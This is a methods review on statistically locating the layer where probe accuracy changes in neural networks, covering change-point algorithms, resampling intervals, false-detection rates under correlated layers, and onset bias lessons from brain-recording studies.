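The choice of kernel determines which changes the method can find. *Consistent change-point detection with kernels* (Garreau and Arlot, 2016) explains that a linear kernel, k(x, y) = xy, reproduces the squared-error cost and so finds only changes in the mean. A polynomial kernel of order 2 also finds changes in the variance. The Gaussian kernel can, in principle, detect any change in the distribution. This can be a disadvantage when looking for the layer where a concept becomes readable, because the Gaussian kernel may also detect a change at a layer where the probe's accuracy only becomes less stable.

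Arlot, Celisse and Harchaoui (2019), in *A Kernel Multiple Change-point Algorithm via Model Selection*, choose the number of breaks in two steps. They first use dynamic programming to find the best segmentation for each number of segments D. They then compare these winners after adding the penalty

(1/n) · [ c₁ log (n − 1 choose D − 1) + c₂D ]

where n is the length of the series and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The binomial term counts the possible segmentations. A 32-layer curve can have one break in 31 places, two breaks in 465 combinations and three in 4,495. With more combinations to choose from, noise is more likely to produce one that fits well by accident, so the penalty rises to compensate.

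Kernels also work on vectors, texts and graphs, so a researcher could give the method a vector of measurements for each layer, such as the probe's score on every prompt. Arlot and colleagues' theory allows more dimensions than observations. It guarantees that, for a series of any length, the chosen segmentation fits the underlying signal almost as well as the best available one. But a segmentation can fit well and still place a break a few layers from its true position.

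### A series that cannot get longer

Garreau and Arlot show that, with independent observations and a suitable penalty constant, their method finds the right number of breaks with high probability, and its error in placing them shrinks in proportion to log(n)/n. The error is a fraction of the whole series, and n grows when someone observes the same process at finer intervals, such as by recording a temperature every second instead of every minute. In a 32-layer network, the only finer division is to measure between the attention and feedforward blocks, which doubles the number of points but can't be repeated. A larger model doesn't provide finer measurements of the same process, because it is a different network.

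The guarantee for a fixed n still applies in principle, but its conditions are hard to meet with only a few dozen points. A suitable penalty constant depends on the size of the jump, the length of the shortest segment and the noise, none of which a researcher knows in advance. The error rate is also less reassuring when converted into layers, because an error proportional to log(n)/n of the depth is log(n) layers times an unknown constant. For a 32-layer model, log(n) is about 3.5.

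Short series also have few positions where a break can be tested. Ailliot and colleagues require at least six points on each side of a break, because a rank test on fewer has little power. This leaves 46 possible positions in a series of 57 points, 21 in a 32-layer model and one in a 12-layer model. In the 12-layer example, that position is after layer 6, so the test cannot place the break correctly, after layer 5. The same rule would exclude any claim that a concept appears in the first five layers, whatever the size of the model.

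Each of these methods also makes assumptions about noise. The kernel guarantees and Ailliot and colleagues' test require independent observations, but the low effective depths that Gahtan and colleagues measured show that successive layers share most of their content. Berlind and colleagues extend their theory to series in which dependence fades with distance, with some loss of precision. The methods also assume that each segment is level apart from noise, so they can represent a steady climb only as a series of steps.

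The squared-error cost gives a deviation of a given size the same weight at every layer, although accuracy is noisier at some layers than at others. With 100 independent prompts, measured accuracy has a standard deviation of five percentage points when true accuracy is 50%, but only one point when it is 99%. *Recursive Multiple Change Point Detection* warns that in series whose behaviour varies over time, the position of the largest CUSUM value may not converge on the true break as the series grows. One remedy is to give noisier observations less weight. *Segmenting Human-LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection* (2026) does this for the sentences of a document, some of which contain much better evidence than others about whether a person or a model wrote them. Researchers could weight layers in a similar way.

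### Many curves instead of one

To produce a depth curve, a researcher runs the model on a sample of prompts, measures each prompt at every layer, and averages over the prompts. The data form a table with one row per prompt and one column per layer, and the main source of uncertainty is which prompts were sampled. A time series, by contrast, is usually treated as a single record with independent noise at each point.

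Depth curves can look deceptively smooth because the probes at different layers are tested on the same prompts. If the 12-layer example came from 100 held-out prompts, each of the early accuracies would have a sampling error of about five points, yet they differ by at most three. The scatter between neighbouring layers is therefore a poor guide to how much the curve would change with a new sample.

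Resampling the prompts gives a more relevant measure of uncertainty. The researcher draws prompts with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original. Each drawn prompt keeps its values at all layers, which preserves the dependence between them. The researcher then recomputes the curve, runs the detector again and records the location of the break. After 1,000 or more repetitions, the range containing the middle 95% of these locations is an approximate 95% interval. It also helps to record how often the detector finds no break, because an interval means little if the break appears in only half of the resamples.

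In a hypothetical 32-layer model, each of 50 prompts has a score that switches from 0 to 1, after layer 10 for 30 prompts and after layer 20 for the other 20. The average curve has two steps, and a single break fitted by squared error falls after layer 10. But in roughly one in ten resamples of the prompts, at least half come from the later group, and the best break moves to layer 20. The 95% interval for the break therefore runs from layer 10 to layer 20, even though the individual scores contain no noise.

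Ailliot and colleagues instead calculate an interval by resampling the points of the series within each segment. In the 50-prompt example, this would almost always put the break after layer 10, so the interval would be a single layer. The method suits a series of separate measurements, such as those from the sediment cores to which they apply it. In simulations with a change after point 20 of 57, its 95% intervals contained the true position about 95% of the time, but less often when the change was small and came after point 10. When applied to layers, the method does not account for the choice of prompts.

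Neuroscientists face the same problem when they estimate when a brain response begins, because all the time points come from the same few participants. *The Neural Correlates of Image Texture in the Human Vision Using Magnetoencephalography* (2021) resampled the complete time courses of 16 participants 1,000 times to estimate the uncertainty of onset and peak times. Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, points out that popular cluster-based tests assign one p-value to a whole cluster of neighbouring time points and do not control errors at any single point. A significant response over a stretch of time therefore does not show when the response began. Similarly, strong evidence that a probe works throughout layers 12 to 20 would not show that the signal starts at layer 12.

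Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, apply resampling to depth curves from a model that predicts protein structures. They resample whole proteins because every layer processes the same ones. In a test on synthetic data with 65 stages, a rule that required three consecutive stages above a threshold found the exact onset, but its interval covered 21 stages and extended down to stage 0. They instead adopted a rule that requires five consecutive stages, which narrowed the interval to a width of one. They recommend reporting the interval with every onset and treating an onset as unresolved if its interval spans a large part of the depth.

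The unit of resampling should match the source of variation. If a study builds 1,000 prompts from 20 templates, the prompts from each template should be resampled together, because resampling them separately would make the interval too narrow. This applies to Usama and Chang's experiment, which combined 100 queries with the same 20 system prompts. Resampling only the held-out prompts also leaves out the uncertainty from training the probes, so a fuller calculation resamples the training prompts too and trains new probes each time.

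Bayesian methods give each possible break location a probability. For a single break, Berlind and colleagues multiply the prior probability of each position by how well a break there explains the data, then scale the results to sum to 1. They build a credible set by adding positions, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches, say, 95%. In their simulations, these sets were about a tenth the size of those from competing methods and still achieved the intended coverage.

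The result depends heavily on the assumed noise. Suppose layer 6 in the 12-layer example had an accuracy of 0.65, roughly halfway between the two levels, instead of 0.79. With equal prior probabilities and noise of 0.05, the probability of a break is about 60% after layer 6 and about 40% after layer 5, so the credible set contains both. With noise of 0.01, the probability of a break after layer 6 rises above 99.9%. A researcher who estimated σ from the scatter between neighbouring layers would use the smaller figure and might be far too confident.

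Conformal methods build confidence sets with fewer assumptions about the form of the data. *Conformal changepoint localization* (2026) tests one on 1,000 film reviews that switch from positive to negative after review 400. When the switch is complete, the 95% confidence set is reviews 400 to 401. When the share of positive reviews falls only from 60% to 40%, the set runs from 326 to 463, nearly 14% of the series. *Changepoint localization via nested exchangeability tests* (2026) adds a test for whether a change occurred and returns a confidence set only if it detects one. Its simulations use half of the observations to make a preliminary estimate, which is workable with 400 points but would leave only 16 layers of a 32-layer model.

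### Use on language models

Researchers have applied these algorithms to language models mostly to track changes during training. Each point in the series is then a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a small model on 100 million words for 30,800 steps and tested it on 67 categories of grammar. For each category, they measured how much more probability the model assigned to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones. They then looked for the training step at which this gap changed, using CUSUM and the Python library ruptures with a Gaussian kernel.

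| Model's preference | Categories | Average break, CUSUM | Average break, ruptures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct from early on | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Correct only later | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Wrong throughout | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

CUSUM places the change in the categories that the model learned late about 13,000 steps after the change in the early ones, while ruptures places the changes in all three groups at nearly the same step. The methods' estimates differ even more for individual categories. For one that tests causative verbs, CUSUM gives step 30,000 and ruptures gives step 8,200. For transitive verbs, CUSUM gives step 350 and ruptures gives step 6,850.

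Part of the discrepancy probably comes from the form of CUSUM that Manna and colleagues use. It takes the difference between the means before and after each checkpoint without weighting for segment length, which favours breaks near the ends of a series. Many of their CUSUM breaks are at step 350 or after step 20,000, whereas the ruptures breaks they list for individual categories all fall between 3,450 and 9,750. Some of the early breaks may still be real, since models change quickly at the start of training. The CUSUM procedure also has no threshold, so it would return the checkpoint with the largest difference as a break in every category even if nothing had changed.

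Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, comes closer to the question of layers. He trained probes for grammatical and other linguistic features at every layer, fitted an S-shaped curve to their accuracy across layers, and used the curve's steepness to measure how abruptly information becomes readable. He did this for 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model, and ran PELT on the 19 steepness values. PELT found one break, at training step 256, where the average steepness rose from 39.57 to 66.02. It was therefore looking for changes over training, although each value summarised a curve over layers.

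Nineteen points is a short series, even compared with depth curves. The gaps between checkpoints also grow from one step at the start of training to 79,000 at the end, and PELT uses only the checkpoints' order. Step 256 is the middle checkpoint of the 19. Rahbar calls the change significant, but PELT provides no p-value, and its result depends on the penalty. The steepness values are also unstable. Across the main experiments, 23% of the fits reached Rahbar's upper limit of 300. In the larger Pythia-1.4B, steepness rose to about 291 early in training and later fell to near zero, yet PELT found no break.

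*What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) counts false alarms, which few of these applications do. It tries to detect deliberate interventions by monitoring the size of a network's weights during training. With one of its statistics, CUSUM and a simpler median-based rule both detected every strong intervention, but only CUSUM raised alarms on the comparison records. Using a well-known algorithm like CUSUM therefore doesn't guarantee few false alarms.

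*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Kopteva, 2026) shows the effect of the penalty most clearly. Kopteva sampled posts several times a day for two months from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, and measured how similar the posts in each sample were. She removed the overall trend from this series, ran PELT with a Gaussian kernel, and selected a penalty with a score modelled on the BIC. This penalty gave 12 breaks. Dividing it by √3 gave 22, and multiplying it by √3 gave 5. In a second series, which measured how far the average post moved between samples, the selected penalty gave 5 breaks, dividing it by √3 gave 17, and multiplying it by √3 gave 3.

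Varying the penalty threefold thus changed the number of breaks by a factor of more than four in one series and more than five in the other. In the 12-layer example, varying it 800-fold made no difference. Kopteva treats all the breaks as candidates and regards those that survive the highest penalty as the strongest. Before interpreting a break as a real transition, she would require several observations on each side and another measurement that changes at the same point. Similarly, a break in probe accuracy across layers would be more convincing if it persisted over a wide range of penalties and coincided with a change in the effect of steering.

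The closest thing to a formal change-point method across layers comes from work on image models. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) measures the similarity between every pair of layers, then uses dynamic programming to divide the stack into k consecutive blocks whose layers are as similar as possible. The search finds the best division for a given k, but it always returns k blocks, even when similarity declines smoothly with the distance between layers.

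Studies that divide language models into phases use simpler rules with the same limitation. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) locates two breaks in each of eight models with a rule that detects bends in a curve and always returns two. The breaks move by one to three layers when the settings change. Henry divides his separation curves at the low points between prominent peaks, and if no peak is prominent enough, a fallback rule still supplies a region. None of these studies tests whether the data contain a break. For deception, refusal and user intent, no published study appears to have run CUSUM, PELT or a kernel method across layers and measured how often it reports a change that isn't there.

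## False detections and correlation between neighbouring layers

A common way to find an onset layer is to test the probe against chance at every layer and report the first layer that passes. At the usual 5% significance level, a layer without any signal passes one time in twenty. If the errors at different layers were independent, the probability of at least one false positive in m layers would be

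1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵐ

The chance of at least one false detection is 40% for 10 layers, 81% for 32 and 98% for 80, so in a model with 32 or more layers the method would usually find an onset even for a concept that the model doesn't represent.

The obvious safeguard is a persistence rule, which requires several consecutive layers to pass. If errors were independent, three given layers would all pass by chance only once in 8,000 attempts. But neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, and researchers test them on the same prompts, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, then after one layer passes by chance, the next also passes about 64% of the time. A quirk of the sample can therefore lift a stretch of layers above the threshold, which looks just like a signal that emerges and persists.

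The same dependence undermines tests that use layers as data points. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect errors in five parts of the references that a 64-layer model generates, such as the authors and the year. They correlated AUROC with layer number across the 32 layers they measured and obtained p-values as low as 0.0000004, treating each layer as an independent observation. When errors carry over from layer to layer, the curve can drift up or down by chance, so the correct p-values are probably much larger, although some of the trends may well be real. They also give a 95% interval of layers 44 to 46 for the peak of the author curve. They describe adding a little random noise to break ties, but not resampling references or topics, so the interval probably understates how far the peak could move on new data.

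### Error rates for tests and for curves

The family-wise error rate is the probability that a set of tests produces at least one false positive. The simplest way to control it is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 32 layers and a significance level of 0.05, each p-value would have to be below 0.0016. This is stricter than necessary when the tests are correlated, so it misses many real effects.

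The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the positive results. If 20 layers pass and one has no signal, that share is 5%. The false detection rate measures false alarms over whole curves, so it depends on every part of the rule, including the threshold and the number of consecutive layers required.

Controlling the false discovery rate is a poor way to find an onset, because the onset depends on the earliest positive layer. One false positive among 20 matters little in the middle of a run of real ones, but it moves the onset if it comes first. The standard method, Benjamini-Hochberg, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most 0.05k/m, and counts the first k as detections. Suppose a 32-layer model has a strong signal in its last 20 layers and none in its first 12. The strong layers have the 20 smallest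 p-values, so the smallest p-value among the other 12 only has to be below 0.05 × 21/32, or 0.033. If errors are independent, at least one of these 12 layers is falsely detected about a third of the time, which makes the reported onset too early.

Methods that control the family-wise error rate can also fail here. Frossard and Renaud (2021), in *The Cluster Depth Tests*, distinguish weak control, which holds only if there is no real effect anywhere, from strong control, which holds for any combination of real and absent effects. A claim about an onset needs strong control because it concerns layers that have no signal when other layers do. Rousselet simulated 20 time points with an effect at only five. As that effect grew, false positives at the other 15 became more common with Benjamini-Hochberg and a cluster-based test, both of which offer only weak control.

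### Measuring how often a rule is wrong

Rahimimovassagh and colleagues measured the false detection rate of persistence rules on Boltz-1, a model that predicts how proteins fold and bind small molecules. It isn't a language model, but it has a stack of 48 blocks that each update a running representation, so neighbouring layers depend on one another in a similar way. A probe at each layer predicts which of a protein's amino acids line the pocket where a small molecule binds. The procedure for finding an onset has five steps:

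1. Shuffle the pocket labels within each protein, so that every protein keeps the same number of positive labels but they no longer mark the real pocket.
2. Train and test a new probe at every layer on these shuffled labels, using the same shuffle throughout the stack. The 48 scores form one null curve.
3. Repeat with new shuffles until there are 100 null curves.
4. At each layer, sort the 100 null scores from lowest to highest and take the 96th as the threshold.
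5. Report the first layer that starts a run of five consecutive layers above their thresholds. If there is no such run, report the onset as unresolved.

Using the 96th-lowest of the 100 null scores as the threshold gives each layer a false-positive probability just under 5%. If the real labels carry no signal, the real score is equally likely to fall in any of 101 positions among the null scores, and only five of those positions are above the threshold.

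Using the same shuffle at every layer preserves the dependence between layers. A shuffle that happens to match some feature of the representation raises the scores of several neighbouring layers together, just as a chance error in the real data would. With a different shuffle at each layer, the null curves would be too jagged to contain many long runs, so the rule would seem to produce fewer false detections than it does. Shuffling within proteins keeps each protein's pocket size fixed. Because some proteins have larger pockets than others, shuffling across proteins would redistribute those sizes and lower the thresholds for reasons unrelated to the probe.

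Rahimimovassagh and colleagues then checked how often the rule detects an onset where none exists. For each of the 100 null curves, they recalculated the thresholds from the other 99 and applied the rule to the curve they had left out. Including that curve in the calculation would have helped raise the thresholds it was tested against, making the measured error rate too low.

| Consecutive layers required | Null curves with a false onset | Expected if layers were independent |
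|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68–71% | 91% |
| 2 | 22–32% | 11% |
| 3 | 12–17% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 5–9% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 4–7% | 0.001% |

The measured ranges cover four groups of proteins, and the last column is calculated for 48 layers that each pass 5% of the time. Correlation makes it less likely that at least one layer passes, because 48 correlated layers offer about as many chances as 23 independent ones. But it also makes long runs of passing layers far more common, so a three-layer rule produces false onsets more than 20 times as often as it would with independent layers.

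With 100 null curves per group, a measured rate of 5% has a standard error of about two percentage points. The results for the five-layer rule are therefore compatible with the intended 5%, while those for the three-layer rule are clearly above it. The right number of layers will differ between models, since long runs are more likely in deeper models and in those with stronger correlation between layers. However, a five-layer rule can't detect a signal that lasts only four layers, and the latest onset it can report in a 32-layer model is layer 28.

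### A false onset 19 stages early

The choice of five came from the 65-stage synthetic data, which Rahimimovassagh and colleagues analysed before they looked at the real model. They generated 200 artificial proteins and added a signal that started at a known stage and grew smoothly. In one version the noise was independent across stages, and in the other the noise at each stage had a correlation of 0.9 with the noise at the stage before.

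The three-stage and five-stage rules both found the exact onset of strong signals, but their results differed for a weak signal that started at stage 20. With independent noise, the three-stage rule placed the onset at stage 22, a small, cautious error. With correlated noise, it placed the onset at stage 1. The scores on this curve ranged only from 0.122 to 0.164, and the threshold was 0.132, so a small fluctuation shared by neighbouring stages was enough to raise three scores near the input above the threshold. The five-stage rule correctly placed the onset at stage 20.

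The comparison reports only one onset for each setting, so it shows that the error can happen but not how often. The five-stage rule's correct answer also looks fragile, because resampling the proteins still gave an interval for the weak signal's onset that ran from stage 0 to stage 22, as wide as with the three-stage rule.

This uncertainty is consistent with a false detection rate of about 5%. That rate comes from curves with no signal at any layer, so it is a form of weak control. It limits how often the rule detects an onset for a concept that can't be read at any layer, but not how often it places the onset of a real signal too early. To measure the second error, a study of deception probes would need simulated curves that have a known onset and match its own data in strength and correlation.

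### When the onset is the first layer

Rahimimovassagh and colleagues applied the five-layer rule to real protein data to test whether pocket information appears later for unfamiliar cases. They divided the test proteins into four groups, according to whether Boltz-1's training data contained related proteins and similar pockets. In all four groups, the probe beat its threshold at all 48 layers, so the onset was layer 0, their label for the output of the first block. They reported this planned comparison as uninformative and didn't change the definition of onset to obtain a difference.

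Probes may often work well at every layer of a language model, as they did in Usama and Chang's experiment with system prompts. If a concept correlates with particular words, a probe can detect it from the first layer, because those words are in the input.

For this situation, Rahimimovassagh and colleagues had specified a second measure in advance, the accumulation depth. If M₀ is the score at the first layer and M_max is the highest score at any layer, it is the first layer l at which

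Mₗ ≥ M₀ + 0.9 (M_max − M₀)

If AUROC starts at 0.60 and peaks at 0.90, for example, the accumulation depth is the first layer at which AUROC reaches 0.87. In the main set of features from Boltz-1, this depth ranged from layer 14 to layer 22. It was greatest for unfamiliar pockets in familiar protein families, as it was in the two other feature sets, at layers 26 and 27. The order of the remaining groups changed between feature sets, so the researchers did not interpret it.

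These depths have no uncertainty intervals, and they depend on the highest score, which is partly noise. In the AUROC example, an error that raised the peak from 0.90 to 0.92 would raise the target from 0.87 to 0.888. On a curve that climbs slowly near the top, that could move the accumulation depth by many layers. Rousselet objects that similar measures in brain research place the onset too late by design, because most of the effect must already be present. This objection is weaker if researchers use accumulation depth to describe where most of the gain has arrived and don't call it an onset. But accumulation depth can be calculated even for a curve of pure noise, so it can't be used to test whether anything changed.

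### Weak signals that look late

The onset layer found by a threshold rule also tends to depend on the strength of the signal and the number of test prompts, as well as on where the signal starts to rise. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 50% up to layer 10 and then rises by two percentage points per layer. With 100 test prompts, an accuracy above about 58.2% is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, and the true accuracy first exceeds this at layer 15. With 2,500 prompts, the threshold falls to about 51.6%, and the onset moves to layer 11. If accuracy for a second concept also starts to rise after layer 10, but by only one point per layer, its onset with 100 prompts is layer 19.

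FieldTrip's *How can I determine the onset of an effect?*, a help page for a brain-recording toolbox, explains the problem with the t-statistic:

t = √N · (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / s

Here N is the number of trials, x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the means in two conditions, and s is the standard deviation. Adding trials increases √N without systematically changing the means or the standard deviation, so t crosses any fixed threshold earlier. For an effect that starts weak and grows, the detected onset is on average too late, and the delay depends on the number of trials.

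A claim that one concept appears before another can be wrong if their probes differ in accuracy. If a harm probe is more accurate than a refusal probe, harm will tend to cross a threshold at an earlier layer even if both signals start at the same layer. Using the same number of prompts for each concept removes one source of the delay but does not remove the difference in signal strength.

Rahimimovassagh and colleagues propose a control that estimates how much a difference in signal strength alone can delay detection. They simulate pairs of datasets with the same proteins, noise and true onset but different signal strengths, so any difference between the detected onsets is due to strength. They would interpret a difference in real data as one of timing only if it exceeded this simulated delay. They don't subtract the delay from the real difference because its size depends on the simulation's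 settings, such as how steeply the signal rises.

The help page suggests modelling the shape of an effect once a test has established that it exists. A simple way is to fit a straight line to the rising part of the curve and extend it back to zero effect. In the example above, this gives layer 10 for all three curves, apart from noise. Accumulation depth also avoids the confound in simple cases, because multiplying the gain by a constant does not move the 90% point. A threshold is still appropriate for finding the earliest layer at which a monitor could detect the concept with a given amount of data.

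### Onsets in brain recordings

Neuroscientists have studied these problems for longer than researchers who probe language models have. Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) record brain activity every few milliseconds, and a typical experiment compares two conditions at hundreds of time points whose noise is correlated. The most popular analysis, a cluster-based permutation test, groups neighbouring time points whose test statistics exceed a threshold, sums those statistics, and compares each sum with the largest sums obtained after shuffling the condition labels.

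Sassenhagen and Draschkow (2019), in *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data do not establish significance*, warned against using cluster-based permutation tests to date the start or end of an effect. Frossard and Renaud explain why a significant cluster may start too early. A chance fluctuation just before the real effect can merge with it into one cluster, and the test gives the whole cluster a single p-value. With the usual threshold, the last point before the effect has about a 5% chance of joining the cluster. For the same reason, the first layers in a run of significant layers can be false positives.

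In Sassenhagen and Draschkow's simulation, the estimated onset was too early in more than 20% of runs, although the most common estimate was too late. Rousselet tested whether other methods do better. He simulated 50 trials of noise and 50 trials of noise plus a signal that started at 160 ms and peaked at 250 ms, measured every 2 ms. He repeated this 10,000 times and estimated the onset with several methods.

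| Method | Median bias | Mean absolute error | Onsets too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change-point detection | 24 ms | 24.8 ms | 5.6% |
| Cluster-based test | 34 ms | 34.0 ms | 0.3% |
| Cluster depth test | 40 ms | 41.5 ms | 3.0% |
| Maximum statistic | 44 ms | 45.8 ms | 1.5% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 22 ms | 48.6 ms | 32.3% |

Benjamini-Hochberg has the lowest median bias only because many very early onsets offset the late ones, and its average error is the largest in the table. The maximum statistic uses a single threshold, derived from the highest value anywhere in each shuffled dataset. This gives strong control of the family-wise error rate, but the threshold is high, so the onsets are late. The cluster-based test rarely placed onsets too early here, unlike in the earlier simulation, which used recorded EEG noise and many electrodes instead of synthetic noise and one electrode. How often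 early onsets occur evidently depends on the data.

Change-point detection had the smallest average error, and Rousselet argues that it also suits the question better. An onset is a lasting absence of an effect followed by a lasting presence, so finding one means comparing two stretches of the series. A change-point method does this by fitting both stretches together, but separate tests at each point don't compare them. Inferring an onset from separate tests means taking the lack of significance before it as evidence of no effect, and assuming that the difference between a significant and a non-significant result is itself significant.

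He set the algorithm to look for two change points, the start and end of the effect, and took the first as the onset. He warns that this method would produce spurious onsets if the two conditions didn't differ, so he suggests first using a test such as the maximum statistic to establish that there is an effect, and then using change-point detection to locate it. For language models, the first step could be a permutation test of whether a probe beats chance at any layer.

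Averaging over participants made the estimates more consistent but didn't remove the bias. With 20 simulated participants, the median onset estimated by change-point detection was still 24 ms late. Comparing two groups can cancel the bias, but only if it is the same in both. Rousselet notes that the bias may differ if the groups have different signal-to-noise ratios, which is the strength-timing confound again.

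Frossard and Renaud's cluster depth tests instead compare the first point of a cluster with the first points of clusters in shuffled data, the second point with the second points, and so on. A strong effect later in a cluster therefore doesn't make its early points significant. Under certain conditions, including noise with the same properties throughout the series, this gives strong control of false detections at each point. But the test has to discard any cluster already present at the first measurement, because its true start is unknown. This is seldom a problem in brain recordings, where a response takes time to develop after a stimulus. In Boltz-1, where every layer was above its threshold, the test would discard every layer.

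The most accurate results come from modelling the whole time course. In *Precise temporal localisation of M/EEG effects with Bayesian generalised additive multilevel models*, Nalborczyk and Bürkner fit a smooth curve to each condition and allow for differences between participants. At each time point, the model gives the probability that the difference between conditions is above zero. They define the onset as the point where the odds in favour of a difference exceed 10 to 1. They tested the method on 10,000 simulated datasets, each with 20 participants and a signal like Rousselet's.

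| Method | Mean bias | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian multilevel model | 0.1 ms | 2.8 ms |
| Change-point detection | 5.2 ms | 6.5 ms |
| Cluster-based test | 6.6 ms | 7.6 ms |
| Holm correction | 29.8 ms | 32.0 ms |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 58.6 ms | 102.5 ms |
| No correction | 70.7 ms | 132.9 ms |

Among the conventional methods, change-point detection did slightly better than cluster-based tests, and Benjamini-Hochberg did far worse than both, which is the same order Rousselet found. The Bayesian model's advantage may be smaller on other signals, because the simulated signal was a smooth hump, which the model fits well. Nalborczyk and Bürkner caution that the best settings, including the odds threshold, may vary with the signal and the noise. In a study of layers, prompts could take the place of participants, but there would be only a few dozen layers to fit instead of 250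 time points. A smooth curve would also tend to blur a real jump between two layers.

### What counts as an independent example

All these error rates depend on correctly identifying the independent units in the data. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026), in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, show how much this can matter. They used 100 questions from each of 16 academic subjects to study whether language models process knowledge questions differently from reasoning questions. As a control, they split the subjects alphabetically into two groups of eight, which should be unrelated to how a model processes the questions.

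A probe for the alphabetical groups on OLMo 3 7B reached a macro-F1 of 0.802 (a score that weights the two classes equally), with a p-value of 0.0001, when the training and test data both included questions from every subject. When the test data contained only subjects absent from the training data, the score fell to 0.574 and the p-value rose to 0.228. In the first test, the probe could learn to recognise anatomy or astronomy questions and associate each subject with its group, without using any feature that the subjects in a group had in common.

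A deception probe can exploit scenarios or templates in the same way. If each scenario is either always honest or always deceptive, the permutation test must shuffle the labels of whole scenarios, as Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad did with subjects. They tried all 12,870 ways to assign eight of 16 subjects to one group. If each scenario has both an honest and a deceptive version, researchers can instead shuffle the labels within each scenario, as with the amino acids of a protein.

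Units that look separate may still be related. Proteins in the same family, for example, have similar sequences and shapes, so Rahimimovassagh and colleagues resampled whole families. Their intervals were roughly twice as wide as when they resampled individual proteins.

### Searching across layers and concepts

A permutation test also has to repeat any search the researcher performed. If someone picks the best of 32 layers and then tests that layer as though it were the only candidate, the p-value is too small. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad therefore selected the best layer again for every relabelling of the subjects.

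For knowledge and reasoning questions in OLMo, they measured the separation between the two groups at 96 sites, three in each of 32 layers, and found it significant at 90 of them after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Few relabellings produced 90 or more significant sites (p = 0.0016). But the largest separation was not significant at their 1% level when they compared it with the largest in each relabelling (p = 0.072). The data are therefore good evidence that the two groups differ somewhere in the stack, but much weaker evidence that the site with the largest separation stands out.

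The location of the best site also changed across three sets of tasks in all five models. In one 64-layer model, it moved from layer 11 to layer 1 and then to layer 5.

The search grows further when a study covers several concepts, models and token positions. With three concepts, five models and four token positions, there are 60 depth curves. If none of them contained a signal, a rule with a 5% false detection rate would still report three onsets on average. Researchers can treat each curve as one test and correct for the number of tests. The Holm method, for instance, multiplies the smallest of m p-values by m, the next smallest by m − 1, and so on, and raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues applied it to 18 comparisons between their groups of proteins, and one p-value rose from 0.026 to 0.23.

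### What a null curve should contain

Shuffling labels removes every difference between the two classes, including surface differences such as vocabulary and prompt length, so a significant result may reflect only those. A control for surface differences has to take layer depth into account, because they may be easier to decode at some layers than at others.

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, studied false detections while developing a test for whether benchmark questions had leaked into a model's training data. The test looks for a characteristic shape in probe accuracy across layers. Braun simulated cases with no leak in which surface differences between the two sets of questions became 50% easier for the probe to read by the last layer. A test that assumed a flat baseline reported a leak in 72% of these cases. Braun then estimated the baseline's true shape by splitting questions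 known to be unleaked into two groups with a similar surface difference. Subtracting this baseline reduced the false-positive rate to 5%.

The correction worked less well on real models because the estimated baseline was noisy, with a standard deviation 1.3 to 1.6 times that of the permutation null. One result's p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 when Braun included the baseline's uncertainty instead of treating the baseline as exact. He also found that resampling questions without retraining the probe gave false-positive rates as high as 9%, while a permutation test that retrained the probe each time stayed near 2%.

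More basically, label shuffling tests whether a probe beats chance, not whether its accuracy changes with depth. A probe with 70% accuracy at every layer would easily beat curves from shuffled labels. If a researcher then ran an algorithm that always returns a break, as in Rousselet's two-step approach, it would place one on the probe's flat accuracy curve. Measuring how often a detector reports a false change requires null curves in which the probe can read a signal that stays level or rises steadily. These curves must also have the same correlation between layers as the real data.

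## Telling an abrupt change from a gradual one

A detector built to find jumps will also split a steadily rising curve into segments. Suppose a probe's accuracy rises by .03 per layer, from .50 at layer 1 to .83 at layer 12. The squared error around the overall mean is 0.1287, and a single break after layer 6 reduces it to 0.0315. The break accounts for 76% of the variation, even though a straight line fits the curve perfectly. With the penalty of 0.0005 that gave one break in the earlier 12-layer example, an exact search divides this curve into six steps of two layers each.

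Even the position of a single break reflects the method rather than the model. On a straight ramp, the mean after a break exceeds the mean before it by the same amount wherever the break falls (.18 in this case). The squared-error method scores each possible break by multiplying the square of this difference by k(L − k)/L, where L is the number of layers and k is the number before the break. This score is highest in the middle, so a straight ramp would give a break after layer 16 in a 32-layer model and after layer 40 in an 80-layer model. A researcher could easily mistake this pattern for a general rule that concepts emerge halfway through a network.

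Statisticians have also found in simulations that gradual change can mislead jump detectors. *Wild binary segmentation for multiple change-point detection* (2014) tried a jump detector on series with linear trends. Very flat trends barely affected the detector, but it tended to report spurious change points near the middle of steeper ones. *Change-point regression with a smooth additive disturbance* (2021) added a smooth wave to a series with six real jumps. When the wave was small or absent, PELT did slightly better than a method that models the smooth part, but it did worse when the wave was larger.

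### Nulls that allow a slope

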